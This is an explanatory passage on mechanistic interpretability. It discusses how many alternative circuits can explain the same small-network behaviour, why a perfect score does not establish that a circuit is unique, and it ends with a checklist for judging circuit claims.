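As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but they did not clearly fall further beyond four gates.

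These totals partly reflect the method of counting. The 85 circuits had to be accurate but not minimal or complete, so some may just be others with extra parts, and a completeness test might reject many of them. The 159 matches are stronger evidence because the paper counted only minimal ones. It also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. These experiments show that a perfect score can't establish that a circuit is unique. All the networks are tiny compared with a language model, so the results don't show how many alternatives a large model has, but nobody has given a reason why a perfect score would establish uniqueness in a larger network.

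Size alone can't identify the right circuit, because several circuits may tie for smallest, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a different explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses several responses. One is to accept any explanation that predicts and controls the behavior, and to state that this is the goal. Another is to require more, for example that the explanation account for all the model's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving parts out. The paper also considers that a unique explanation may not be available, much as two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

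Even when many sets pass, an analyst can say that a set is enough to produce the behavior, or that removing it eliminates the behavior, for the inputs and replacements tested. Calling it *the* mechanism requires evidence against the alternatives. If faithfulness is monotone, a single test can also show that every faithful circuit contains a given part. The test is to remove that part from the full model and check whether what remains is unfaithful. In the example of the five voting heads, no head meets this condition.

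### A checklist for judging a claim

1. Which inputs, replacement values and output did the analyst use? An influence figure without them can't be checked or compared.
2. How well does the set work alone, on individual inputs as well as on average? An empty set should fail the same test.
3. How much of the behavior remains after the analyst removes the set from the full model? If a lot remains, the set probably lacks backups.
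4. What does "minimal" mean here? A circuit from which no single part can go may still be many times larger than necessary.
5. Did the set beat at least 29 random sets with the same number of parts in each layer, without a loss? A comparison with the next-best candidates is more convincing.
6. Did the analyst measure the final effect on inputs that neither training nor the search had used? For an influence, 738 independent pairs give an error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence.
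7. If the analyst measured the effect on the search data, how many sets did the search consider? The sample should be large enough to cover all of them.
8. Does the search find the same set again with a different random seed or order? If not, ask which parts appear every time.
9. Does the analyst claim to have found a set that can produce the behavior, or the only one? The second claim needs a search for alternatives.
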